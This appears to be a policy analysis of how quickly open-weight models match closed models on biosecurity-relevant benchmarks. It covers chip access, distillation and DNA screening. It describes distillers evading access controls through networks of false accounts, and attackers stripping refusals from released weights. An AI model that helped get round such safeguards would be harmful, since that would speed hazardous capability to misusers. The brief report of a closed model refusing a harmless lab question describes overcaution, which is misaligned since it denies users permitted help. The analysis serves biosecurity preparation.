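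The study is also relevant to whether a developer can release a model's weights without giving it dangerous knowledge of biology. OpenAI filtered hazardous text out of gpt-oss's training data and cut several of the biology datasets roughly in half. The model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which had similar general ability and was trained without that cut. Removing much more data might work better, but it would also make the model less useful to legitimate users.

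### Four tests in 2026

By 2026, SecureBio was using three other knowledge tests alongside the VCT. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) has 200 questions on routine laboratory work. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) has 100 questions on work with pathogens that biosecurity experts consider especially open to misuse. World-Class Biology (WCB) has 96 questions that require knowledge only a few specialists have, and models must write out their answers instead of choosing from a list. SecureBio has also released a revised VCT, called VCT-v2, that is harder to answer by shortcuts.

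SecureBio publishes its scores for closed models in reports on each major release. The most useful open-weight scores come from the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), in which the company Reflection ran the same tests on its new model, Beam, and on twelve other open-weight models. This table combines the two:

| Test | Experts | Best closed score found | Best open-weight score | Gap in points |
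|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT-v2 | 21% | about 61% (GPT-6.2 Astra, November) | 56.4% (GLM-5.2, June; text questions only) | 5 |
| HPCT | 31% | 64.7% (GPT-5.5, April) | 61.0% (Beam, November) | 4 |
| MBCT | 33% | about 60% (GPT-5.6 Sol, June) | 59.3% (Kimi K3, July) | 1 |
| WCB | 14% | 68% (GPT-5.6 Sol, June) | 47.9% (Kimi K3, July) | 20 |

The GPT-5.5 score is from SecureBio's assessment in April, and the two GPT-5.6 Sol scores are from SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives numbers only for the virology results, so a newer closed model may well have scored higher on one of the other tests, in which case the true gap on that test would be wider.

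On three of the four tests the gap is five points or less, and every model in the table scores far above the experts. On WCB, the best open-weight model is 20 points behind, which is too large a gap to be due to chance, even with only 96 questions.

Differences in how the two organisations ran the tests could explain part of the gap. Reflection had three open-weight models grade the WCB answers, and they may be stricter or more lenient than SecureBio's graders. SecureBio's own results also vary. It gave GPT-5.5 a score of 53.2% in April, but in June it described GPT-5.6 Sol's 68% as about nine points better than GPT-5.5, which implies that GPT-5.5 scored about 59%. A six-point shift would erase the gap on any of the other three tests but leave most of the gap on WCB.

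Reflection also had a reason to want high scores for its competitors. It argues that releasing Beam adds little risk because people can already download equally capable models, an argument that gets stronger the better those models score. But there is no sign that it biased the results. It gave the models the same output limit and ran each test three times.

### From points to months

On the MBCT, Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.5, which scored 56.2% and came out 95 days before Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights. It fell just short of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had given to a limited group of organisations 31 days before the weights were published. The lag was therefore one to three months, depending on the closed model used for comparison.

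None of the 13 open-weight models has matched GPT-5.5, which is more than seven months old, on the HPCT. But the gap is about four questions out of 100, so Beam or GLM-5.2 could have matched it on a slightly different set of questions. GLM-5.2 had already scored 60.7% in June.

The lag on WCB is longer and harder to dismiss. GPT-5.2 Pro, from December 2025, refused about 16% of the questions and scored 63.2% on the rest. Counting every refusal as a wrong answer would lower its score to about 53%, still five points above Kimi K3. Almost a year later, no open-weight model in Reflection's comparison has reached that level.

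DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 52% on the VCT, the same as GPT-5.5, which came out one day earlier. Those scores imply a lag of one day, which isn't believable. Reflection gave DeepSeek only the 107 VCT-v2 questions that have no images, while SecureBio gave GPT-5.5 the full original test. The comparison with R1 in 2025 had much the same problem. Virologists do about equally well with and without the image questions, but models may not.

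Another way to estimate the lag on the VCT is to divide the gap in scores by the rate at which closed models improve. The best closed score rose from 43.8% in April 2025 to about 61% in November 2026, or about 0.9 points a month. At that rate, the five-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and GLM-5.2 equals about five months of progress. If closed models do better on text questions than on the whole test, the real lag is longer.

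| Test | Rough lag | Main weakness of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| MBCT | 1 to 3 months | no figures for the newest closed models |
| VCT | about 5 months | open-weight models answered text questions only |
| HPCT | over 7 months so far | a gap of about four questions |
| WCB | almost 12 months so far | different graders |

Reflection did not test Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model on general indices since November, so either of the last two waits may already have ended.

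The average of the four lags is close to the general estimates, but the differences between them are more informative. Open-weight models are close behind on multiple-choice questions about laboratory problems, and much further behind when they have to supply rare knowledge in their own words. Gradient described a similar pattern in law and medicine. The shorter lags are probably the relevant ones for a novice, whose difficulty is getting routine techniques to work. The knowledge that WCB covers would matter more to someone already skilled.

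*BioStudyBench* (Li, Karim and Gensbigler, 2026), a benchmark of biomedical data analysis, also fits this pattern. It gave eight models the research questions behind 25 recent studies and checked whether their answers agreed with the published findings. When models could download and analyse data, GLM-5.3 passed 81.3% of the tasks and the best closed models passed 94.7%. When they had to predict the findings from their training alone, GLM-5.3 passed 26.7% and GPT-6 Astra passed 50.7%. Part of that second gap may exist because GPT-6 Astra's training data runs three months later than GLM-5.3's.

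Working biologists may notice much smaller differences. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), an expert graded several models' reports on a harmless question about preparing clinical samples. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both scored 85% at their highest effort setting. At a lower setting, Kimi and Claude Opus 5 each scored 75%, and DeepSeek scored 60%. Claude Opus 5.5, the newest closed model, refused to answer on biosecurity grounds. One question and one grader can't establish a ranking.

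### Tests that run out of room

A test can show a gap only while the better model can still improve its score. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 got a perfect score in every run of one DNA design task. GLM-5.2 and two other open-weight models later did the same in Reflection's tests. The gap on that task is now zero and will stay zero however much closed models improve.

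Older biology tests also became too easy for the models. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) noted that o1 scored about 87% on a test of knowledge relevant to weapons, compared with 60% for experts. That was one reason to build harder tests like the VCT.

Scores of around 60% may leave less room for improvement than they appear to. SecureBio found a few VCT questions on which models consistently disagreed with the experts' answers. If the official answers were wrong or debatable on, say, a fifth of a test's questions, even a perfect virologist would score only about 80%. The open-weight scores are also suspiciously close. Five models are within one point of each other at the top of the HPCT, and another five are within half a point on the MBCT, despite having different developers and very different sizes. They may be failing the same questions. Similar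 training data could also explain the clustering, but if the questions are the cause, the one-point gap on the MBCT understates the difference in ability.

The gap can also shrink because closed models stop improving. SecureBio found that GPT-6.2 Astra was not distinctly better at biology than GPT-6 Astra. It scored about three points higher on the VCT and slightly higher on the HPCT, but lower on the MBCT and WCB. Open-weight models have kept improving. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives gpt-oss, from August 2025, a score of 47.4% on the MBCT. Kimi K3 scored 12 points higher a year later. If the best closed models don't improve, the next open-weight release could match them at the current pace of open-weight development.

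It is too early to say that frontier models' progress in biology has slowed in general. On the VCT, the best score by a closed model rose by about eight points in the year before April 2026 and by about nine in the seven months after.

A pause at the frontier also affects the preparation window less than it affects the gap. Once a closed model has crossed a danger threshold, the time until an open-weight model crosses it depends on how fast open-weight models improve, not directly on how much further closed models advance in the meantime.

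### Catching up with the models of mid-2025

Two decisions in 2025 make it possible to measure how long Chinese open-weight models take to reach a fixed level of biological capability. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May with its strongest biological safeguards to date, because it could not rule out that the model would substantially help a novice. On 17 July, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent and treated it as having "High" capability in biology, its label for models that could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. It had placed o3 below that level in April. Both companies acted as a precaution, without having shown that their models crossed a danger threshold.

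Opus 4's safeguards make its ability hard to measure. In SecureBio's tests, it refused more than half of the MBCT and more than 90% of the HPCT. On the questions that remained, it scored higher than GPT-5.5 did almost a year later. If we accept its MBCT score, the first open-weight model to reach that level was Kimi K3, 14 months after Opus 4. But the questions Opus 4 answered may have been the easier ones, and it answered too few HPCT questions for a useful comparison.

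The VCT is a better guide. GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% when SecureBio tested it in April 2026, the highest of any model SecureBio had tested, so Opus 4 must have scored lower. ChatGPT Agent, an earlier OpenAI model, very likely would have scored lower too. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 52% on the text questions when it came out in April, and GLM-5.2 scored 56.4% in June. Allowing for the missing images, open-weight models had probably matched both of the 2025 models in virology by some point between April and June 2026, 11 to 13 months after Opus 4 and 9 to 11 months after ChatGPT Agent.

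The real lag may have been shorter. Reflection's comparison leaves out Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.2, which came out in late 2025 and could have reached the same level earlier. An attacker could also have started sooner by modifying an open-weight model. gpt-oss came out 19 days after ChatGPT Agent, and after OpenAI retrained it, it matched o3 on SecureBio's tests. Much of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding a web browser, and someone with the weights can do both.

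So by test scores, it took about a year, and perhaps less, before people could download models as capable as those Anthropic and OpenAI had put behind their strongest safeguards. The open-weight models also refused far less often. GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use biology tasks SaferAI set it. When Reflection gave 13 models a set of high-risk requests from SecureBio, ten of the models refused 36% or less of the requests.

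### Novices in real laboratories

These comparisons are all based on test scores. A model that answers questions better than a virologist doesn't necessarily make a novice better at virology, because the novice still has to know what to ask, recognise a wrong answer, and carry out the laboratory steps by hand.

A randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices attempted tasks modelled on virology work. One group could use AI models, and the other had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. Only a handful of people in each group succeeded, so the difference could easily be chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. AI made success on a typical task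 an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

The models of that summer already scored about twice as high as virologists on the VCT, so a score well above expert level doesn't turn a novice into an expert. But the trial can't rule out that AI helped a good deal, since the upper end of the interval is more than a doubling. Open-weight models had roughly reached the level of those mid-2025 models by spring 2026, so the trial is a fair guide to how much they could help a novice then, but a weaker guide to Kimi K3 and its successors.

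The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a smaller study that Reflection ran with a newer open-weight model. Twenty people without a science background had five hours to write a plan for producing a dangerous virus, ten of them with Beam and ten with Kimi K3. Nobody did any laboratory work, and an expert graded the plans. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total.

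Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift, but the study can't support that because it had no comparison group using only a search engine. Every participant had a model. If the worry is that one capable novice in many will succeed, the person who scored 56 also matters more than the median of zero. However, a good plan on paper may fail in the lab, where most participants in the larger trial got stuck.

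Some of the help does work outside a computer. SecureBio had o4-mini write the code for a laboratory robot that joins pieces of DNA, while a person passed on photographs and error messages. All three attempts succeeded. SecureBio still cautions that its tests cover a small part of what an attack would require and don't show that AI has definitively made one easier. Robots remove some of the manual work that novices find hardest, so results from people working by hand may become less relevant as laboratories automate.

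Nobody appears to have published a trial of late-2026 models, open-weight or closed, on the scale of the 2025 trial. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for its more capable models.

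## What sets the length of the lag: computing power, distillation and release decisions

A developer with more computing power can train larger models, run more experiments and serve more users. American developers have many times more of it than Chinese ones, which helps explain why Chinese models trail. It is harder to explain why they trail by only a few months, or to predict whether that will last.

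### Who has the chips

Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. China's share is lower when counted by owner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies. That figure excludes smuggled chips, which made up about a third of China's computing power by Epoch AI's median estimate. Including them would raise the share to between 7% and 8%.

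The difference between individual companies is just as large. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

US export controls have done a lot to keep China's own chip industry behind. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to make 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with 5.9 million from Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so its output would provide less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to a processor fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. Chinese manufacturers make little of it, and Huawei has relied partly on foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

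Chinese developers can get around the controls, though. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China through 2025, and developers can also rent chips through cloud services. Policy has also changed. By early March 2026, Nvidia had made about 250,000 H200 chips to supply Chinese customers, then reportedly stopped while it waited for Beijing to approve the imports, according to the Institute for Progress. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s in one year would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. In November, Washington announced further restrictions. The computing gap therefore depends on decisions in Washington and Beijing that could change within months.

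Ten times as much computing power also improves a model less than one might expect. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Training a model with ten times as much computing power roughly doubled its odds of answering a question correctly on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, which would raise a score of 50% to about 69%. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, suggests that such diminishing returns may be why American developers' vast resources have given them only a modest lead.

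### Cheaper training moves the leader too

Better chips and algorithms keep lowering the cost of reaching any given level of performance. Training a model to recognise images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of this trend. The access effect is that more developers can afford a given level of performance. The performance effect is that every developer, including the biggest spender, can get a better model for the same budget.

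On this account, cheaper training eventually brings every capability to followers but doesn't remove the leader's advantage, because by the time a follower can afford the leader's old model, the leader has a better one. The exception is a task with a ceiling, such as reading handwritten digits. Programs passed 99% accuracy on that task in the early 2000s, and the leaders have had almost nothing left to gain since.

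Pilz and colleagues initially assume that each developer can use only the models it trains, but they point out that publishing weights removes this limit. Someone who downloads a model does not have to pay to train it, so the important follower for misuse is the strongest developer willing to publish its weights.

If a follower always has a tenth of the leader's computing power and both benefit equally from better algorithms, the follower reaches the leader's present level once the computing power needed for it has fallen tenfold. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that this requirement falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. By this rough calculation, better algorithms alone would bring the follower to that level in 25 months at the slowest rate and a little under seven at the fastest.

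The follower's computing power also grows. Epoch AI finds that worldwide additions of computing capacity have grown by a factor of 2.5 a year since 2024. If the follower's computing power grew at that rate, the wait would be 5.5 to 14 months. Most measured lags are at the short end of that range or below it, so either algorithms are improving at close to the fastest estimated rate, or Chinese developers are making up part of the gap in some other way.

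By the same calculation, the lag stays the same as long as the rate of improvement and the ratio between the two sides' computing power don't change. In April 2026, Epoch AI weakly guessed that the overall computing gap between the US and China had not changed much, and that this was why the capability gap hadn't either.

Research since 2023 mostly suggests that the follower is in a worse position than the simple model implies. Mertens and colleagues found that computing power accounted for 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier, where the amount used to train the top model had grown about 5,000-fold. Better techniques mattered much more for small models, and the computing power that major developers needed to reach a low fixed score fell 50-fold in about two years. The study's data end in early 2025, before most reasoning models came out.

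Better algorithms help large developers more than small ones, because some methods save much more computing power in large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that efficiency has improved by a factor of tens of thousands for developers training at the largest scales, and by far less for smaller developers. Moonshot, whose model has 2.8 trillion parameters, probably gets most of this benefit, but a university group would not.

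Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) proved in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that if the leader's spending grows exponentially while the follower's stays fixed, the difference in their scores always shrinks towards zero on a test with a maximum score. On a measure without a maximum, the difference can last or grow forever. It grows, for example, if the measure rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase in computing power, as general capability indices roughly do. Fogelson and colleagues name synthetic biology as a field where the right measure could be one with or without a maximum.

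The lag in months can behave differently from the score gap, because the time it takes to match a model doesn't depend on how the model is scored. Suppose a leader and a follower start level, and better technology multiplies the value of everyone's computing power by ten each year. The leader also triples its spending each year, while the follower's spending stays flat. The follower then reaches the leader's first-year level about six months late and its second-year level almost a year late. On a test with a maximum score, their scores would converge while the lag kept growing. A shrinking score gap is therefore poor evidence that the time available to prepare is shrinking.

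### How distillation works

Chinese developers may also close part of the gap by training on the answers of American models. The developer writes many questions or tasks, often variations on one pattern, and sends them to the stronger model (the teacher). It then discards the bad answers, by hand or with software, and trains its own model (the student) to produce answers like the ones it kept. The student learns from worked solutions that would have been expensive to create.

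Distillation can use small amounts of data. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one of the papers, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

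Developers can use a teacher model for more than its answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers to provide the reward for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. DeepSeek also allegedly asked Claude to write out reasoning that could have led to a finished answer. Other developers collected tasks for their models to practise on.

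Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the developers allegedly went through resellers. The resellers run networks of accounts opened under false pretences and mix the distillation requests with ordinary ones. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once, and when Anthropic closed an account, another took its place. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours.

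Anthropic's first allegations, in February 2026, covered more than 16 million exchanges by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The figures it published in September, as reported in EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026), are much higher:

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Rough daily rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
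| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

OpenAI has made similar accusations. It told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. On 30 September it accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). Three US security agencies named six Chinese companies in an advisory that month.

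China's commerce ministry called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound". At a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to a US official. They said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property but promised nothing specific. Distillation is indeed standard and is not illegal, and American developers use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute is over using false accounts and breaking terms of service that restrict training rival models.

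### How many months distillation saves

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disputed this, saying engineering, algorithms, data and model design had also contributed. Neither side estimated these effects in months.

The published counts of exchanges can't show how much distillation saved each developer, because they don't show how many answers it used or how much its model improved. Alibaba had more than six times as many exchanges as Moonshot between May and July, but Moonshot's Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro led the open-weight field in the second half of the year. Measuring the saving properly would require training the same model with and without the American models' answers. Only the developers could do that, and they have no reason to publish the result.

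Epoch AI used published experiments to try to estimate how much computing power distillation saves. When DeepSeek trained small Qwen models on answers from its own R1, the models needed several times less computing power than with ordinary training to reach a given score on a science test, and at least a hundred times less on a mathematics test. These results differ too much to be a good basis for a general estimate. After looking at broader sets of tests, Epoch AI guessed that distillation cuts the computing power needed by a factor of several, but probably less than ten.

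How many months distillation saves depends on how fast algorithmic progress reduces the computing power needed for training. If distillation cut that requirement to a quarter, a follower would save 15 months under the slowest estimate of progress used above and four months under the fastest. Even four months is about as long as many measured lags. Distillation could therefore matter a great deal, but the cut to a quarter is a guess, and the calculation assumes that the saving applies to everything a model can do.

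That last assumption is doubtful. Distillation mainly passes on what the student's developer asks about. The campaigns Anthropic described in February concentrated on reasoning, coding and the use of software tools, and biology was not among the listed targets. Closed models also refuse many hazardous biology questions, so their answers are harder to collect. Epoch AI says that distilled models often do worse on tests that need a lot of factual recall. This fits the long lag on World-Class Biology, the test of rare specialist knowledge, but it doesn't prove that distillation is the reason.

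Lambert thinks distillation is becoming less important because developers now get more of their improvement from reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts. A teacher model can still provide tasks and grade those attempts, but the developer needs its own computing power to run the training.

The Chinese models of 2027 will be a better test of whether distillation explains the short lag. In October, Anthropic reported that new safeguards had cut the data distillers could collect by 90% to 99%. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, so it had probably gathered most of that model's training data before the safeguards. If distillation from Claude is the main reason for the short lag, the 2027 models should fall further behind, unless their developers switch to distilling another company's models.

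### Models that Western developers hold back

The measured lag starts when a closed model becomes public, but its developer has had the model for longer. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it, according to SemiAnalysis. The first open-weight model to match it came 16 months after that release, nearly two years after GPT-4's training ended. For Anthropic's Mythos, SemiAnalysis assumes that training ended in mid-February 2026, which would be 114 days before the public got Claude Fable 5.

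Chinese developers also finish their models some time before publishing them, so the technical gap isn't necessarily greater than the measured lag. A closed developer's months of private testing still add to the time available to prepare if the developer uses them to look for dangerous abilities and warn people who could act on the findings.

Holding a model back may also slow Chinese developers. They can't distil a model they have no access to, and they learn less about what is possible. After OpenAI released o1, several developers built reasoning models within months, partly because they now knew that the approach worked. When Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to vetted users, it announced what the model could do, so competitors still learned what was possible even though they couldn't train on the model's answers.

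### Whether Chinese developers will keep publishing

The lag for downloadable models also depends on whether developers choose to release the weights. Alibaba and Z.ai have so far kept their newest flagship models closed, but companies can easily reverse such decisions. Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek-R1's success, while Meta went from arguing that open models were "the Path Forward" to preparing a closed one.

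The main reason to expect a government restriction is the danger of the models themselves. Mark Witzke, who studies US-China technology policy at the University of California San Diego, told Shen (2026) in July that as open-weight models approach the hacking and biological risks of Mythos, China may decide, as the US did, that they are too dangerous to release. Anyone can download an open-weight model and use it against Chinese companies and hospitals as easily as American ones.

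The need for revenue could have the same effect without any government decision. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Letting other companies sell access to its model helped Moonshot when it was short of chips in July, but a developer with enough chips gives up revenue by doing this.

Developers still have strong reasons to publish. Open releases win users abroad who would hesitate to send data to a Chinese company. They also support the story that Chinese developers are keeping up with the frontier. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), also by Lambert, calls that story crucial to raising money. Chinese developers build on each other's published work, so one that stopped publishing would weaken a system it benefits from. The government wants cheap AI throughout Chinese manufacturing,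 and open-weight models are a convenient way to get it.

Beijing's draft export controls of October 2026 favour continued publication, at least for now. They exempt technology already public through open-source releases, but don't settle how to treat a model whose weights haven't yet been published. Even if approval is automatic at first, as Brand and Lambert expect, the government could later start refusing it.

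Events since Witzke's warning are the best evidence that China won't ban open releases soon. In August, Z.ai published GLM-5.3, a model close to Mythos Preview in hacking, and in November Moonshot published a stronger general model. The Chinese government stopped neither release. Since it tolerated GLM-5.3, it probably won't restrict open releases in general unless an incident changes its mind. It is more likely that individual companies will close their best models for commercial reasons.

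Even a complete halt to Chinese open-weight releases would have a limited effect, because Amazon's Ergo is also downloadable. Without any Chinese models, the lag on 3 December would have been about six months instead of three. A halt might eventually add more than three months to the lag, since Western open-weight developers also learn from published Chinese work.

### Steady, shrinking or growing

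In February 2026, Lambert put the lag at about six months and expected it to hold steady, with six to nine months by far the most likely range. By the middle of the year, Lambert was surprised that the closed developers' greater resources had not widened the gap, but still expected them to pull clearly ahead. One reason was that Lambert thought Chinese open-weight developers might have trouble raising funds by late 2026, with the effects showing in their models three to nine months later. Another was that closed developers have many more people using their models for real work, and can train on what those users do.

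The case for convergence rests on SemiAnalysis's finding that catch-up times halved from era to era. That trend will probably reach a limit soon, because copying takes time even when the method is known. A small academic team needed seven months to come close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, and a new training run alone takes perhaps three months. To catch up much faster than that, followers would have to guess the next method before the leader releases it.

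The lag may grow because the leaders can use AI to speed up their own research and have more chips to run it on. In April, Epoch AI described the gains from this as perhaps noticeable but not yet game-changing, and expected them to become so within a few years. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the ECI, which beat the previous record by five points and was above the earlier trend. Epoch AI cautions that this is one data point, and it doesn't show that AI-assisted research caused the jump.

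Better algorithms also need chips to run on. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which a new algorithm helps only developers with enough computing power to use it. Automated research then can't produce arbitrarily large advances until the leader has accumulated that computing power. This would slow the leader, but it would slow a follower with a tenth of the chips even more.

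How much a faster leader would lengthen the lag depends on how quickly knowledge spreads. In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the follower advances through its own research and also closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month by learning from the leader. If both sides' research proceeds at constant speed, the gap settles where:

lag in months = (1 − follower's research speed / leader's research speed) / share of the gap closed each month

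Suppose the follower closes a fifth of the gap each month by learning from the leader, and does its own research half as fast. The lag is then 2.5 months. If AI doubles the leader's research speed and leaves the follower's unchanged, the score gap triples, but the lag only rises to 3.75 months. The lag can't exceed five months however fast the leader goes, because a faster leader also gives the follower more to learn from.

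That limit holds only while knowledge spreads at the same rate. If the follower could close only a tenth of the gap each month, the limit would be ten months. Closed developers can slow the spread by blocking distillation, publishing less about their methods and using their best models internally before releasing them. The forecast of a growing lag is therefore most convincing if the leaders become more secretive as well as faster.

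## How much time access restrictions buy on biological capability

The preparation window for a danger threshold is the difference between two dates:

preparation window = date an open-weight model crosses the threshold − date a closed model crosses it

The time that access restrictions buy on a given biological threshold could be much longer than Epoch AI's general lag of four months, or it could already have run out.

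### Why a four-month lag need not mean a four-month window

Developers set more than one threshold for biological capability, and closed models have probably not crossed all of them. *BioTIER* collects the developers' own ratings of models from the first half of 2026. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.8 could plausibly help people with basic technical training to pursue known biological weapons. It placed the model below a second threshold, which covers helping experts and creating new weapons. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 "High" in biology, while Google DeepMind rated Gemini 3.1 Pro below its critical level.

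Access restrictions may no longer be gaining any time on the lower threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI first applied their strongest biological safeguards to models in mid-2025, and open-weight models had probably caught up with those models on virology questions by June 2026. If the 2025 models had crossed the threshold, refusals by today's closed models gain no further time on it. If GPT-5.5 was the first closed model to cross, restrictions could still be gaining time. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.5 came out eleven months apart, so which of them crossed first matters more than whether open-weight models trail by four months or six.

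The lag in biology also depends on the skill. Rough estimates from individual tests ranged from one to three months for routine molecular biology to almost a year for rare specialist knowledge, where open-weight models had not yet caught up. How soon an open-weight model follows a closed one across a risk threshold therefore depends on which skills that threshold requires.

An open-weight model can also gain dangerous capabilities after its release, because people can build better software around it or train it further. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes how a model that can plan, call other programs and act on the results becomes more capable than the model alone. Junior researchers used one such system, CRISPR-GPT, to carry out successful gene-editing experiments. Further training can also add data that a developer left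 out. Evo 2 is a model trained on DNA sequences, and its developers excluded viruses that infect humans from the training data. After other researchers trained it on 110 of those viruses, it gained a modest ability to identify coronavirus variants that evade immunity.

Suppose an open-weight model published in November falls just short of a threshold that a closed model crosses on 1 January. In February someone releases better tools for the open-weight model, and with them every copy downloaded since November crosses the threshold too. The delay lasted about a month, and anyone watching only for new model releases would have missed its end.

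Access restrictions buy no time if a biological capability first appears in a fully open-source tool, because there is no closed version to restrict. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that looked closely at 57 of the most advanced AI tools for biology and found that 61.5% of those it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source.

### What defenders could finish in that time

DNA synthesis screening is the defence aimed most directly at this kind of attack. Companies that make DNA to order and post it to laboratories can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is.

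Governments have been slow to require this. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes US screening as the product of a series of reactive steps after chemists built the poliovirus from scratch in 2002. According to the US health department's page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (ASPR), the White House published a framework on 29 April 2024 that tied federal research funding to buying DNA from suppliers that screen, and an executive order on 5 May 2025 directed agencies to revise or replace it.

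The replacement policy came on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline. It takes full effect in October 2027, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's commentary *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Writing the policy took 18 months and phasing it in will take another 11, so neither step would fit into a ten-month window.

Under the new policy, suppliers must check every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA) with software that a federal standards agency, NIST, has verified. They must also verify customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for eight years. Benchtop machines, which print DNA inside a laboratory, must block any job that the software hasn't authorised. But the policy binds only people and organisations that take federal money for life sciences research. Covering everyone else would require a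 law. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) notes that senators introduced a bill on 4 February 2026. NTI wants Congress to pass one early in the term that starts in January 2027, with binding rules due a year later, so the rules would arrive in early 2028 at the earliest.

A single company could move much faster, and could probably start screening within even a short window. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a guide from the Institute for Progress (IFP), notes that free screening software already exists and cites a study in which AI cut the cost of checking a customer from $14.04 to $1.18. But an attacker can go to another company. In IFP's model of an attacker's choices, raising the share of companies that screen from 10% to 20% hardly helps, and the benefit rises quickly only above 50% or 60%. IFP's target is more than 80% by 2030.

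It is harder to estimate how long pathogen surveillance takes to build. *100 days into the BDBV response* (2026), from CEPI, a coalition that funds vaccine development, estimates the time from an outbreak's first case to its being reported to the World Health Organization. This took three months for the Ebola epidemic that began in 2014, one month for COVID-19, and less than two weeks for the 2026 outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a relative of Ebola. These delays don't show how long it takes to build a surveillance system, but the three outbreaks span twelve years. *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow* (2026), from IPPS, the secretariat that monitors progress on the 100 Days Mission, still found persistent weaknesses in early detection in 2025.

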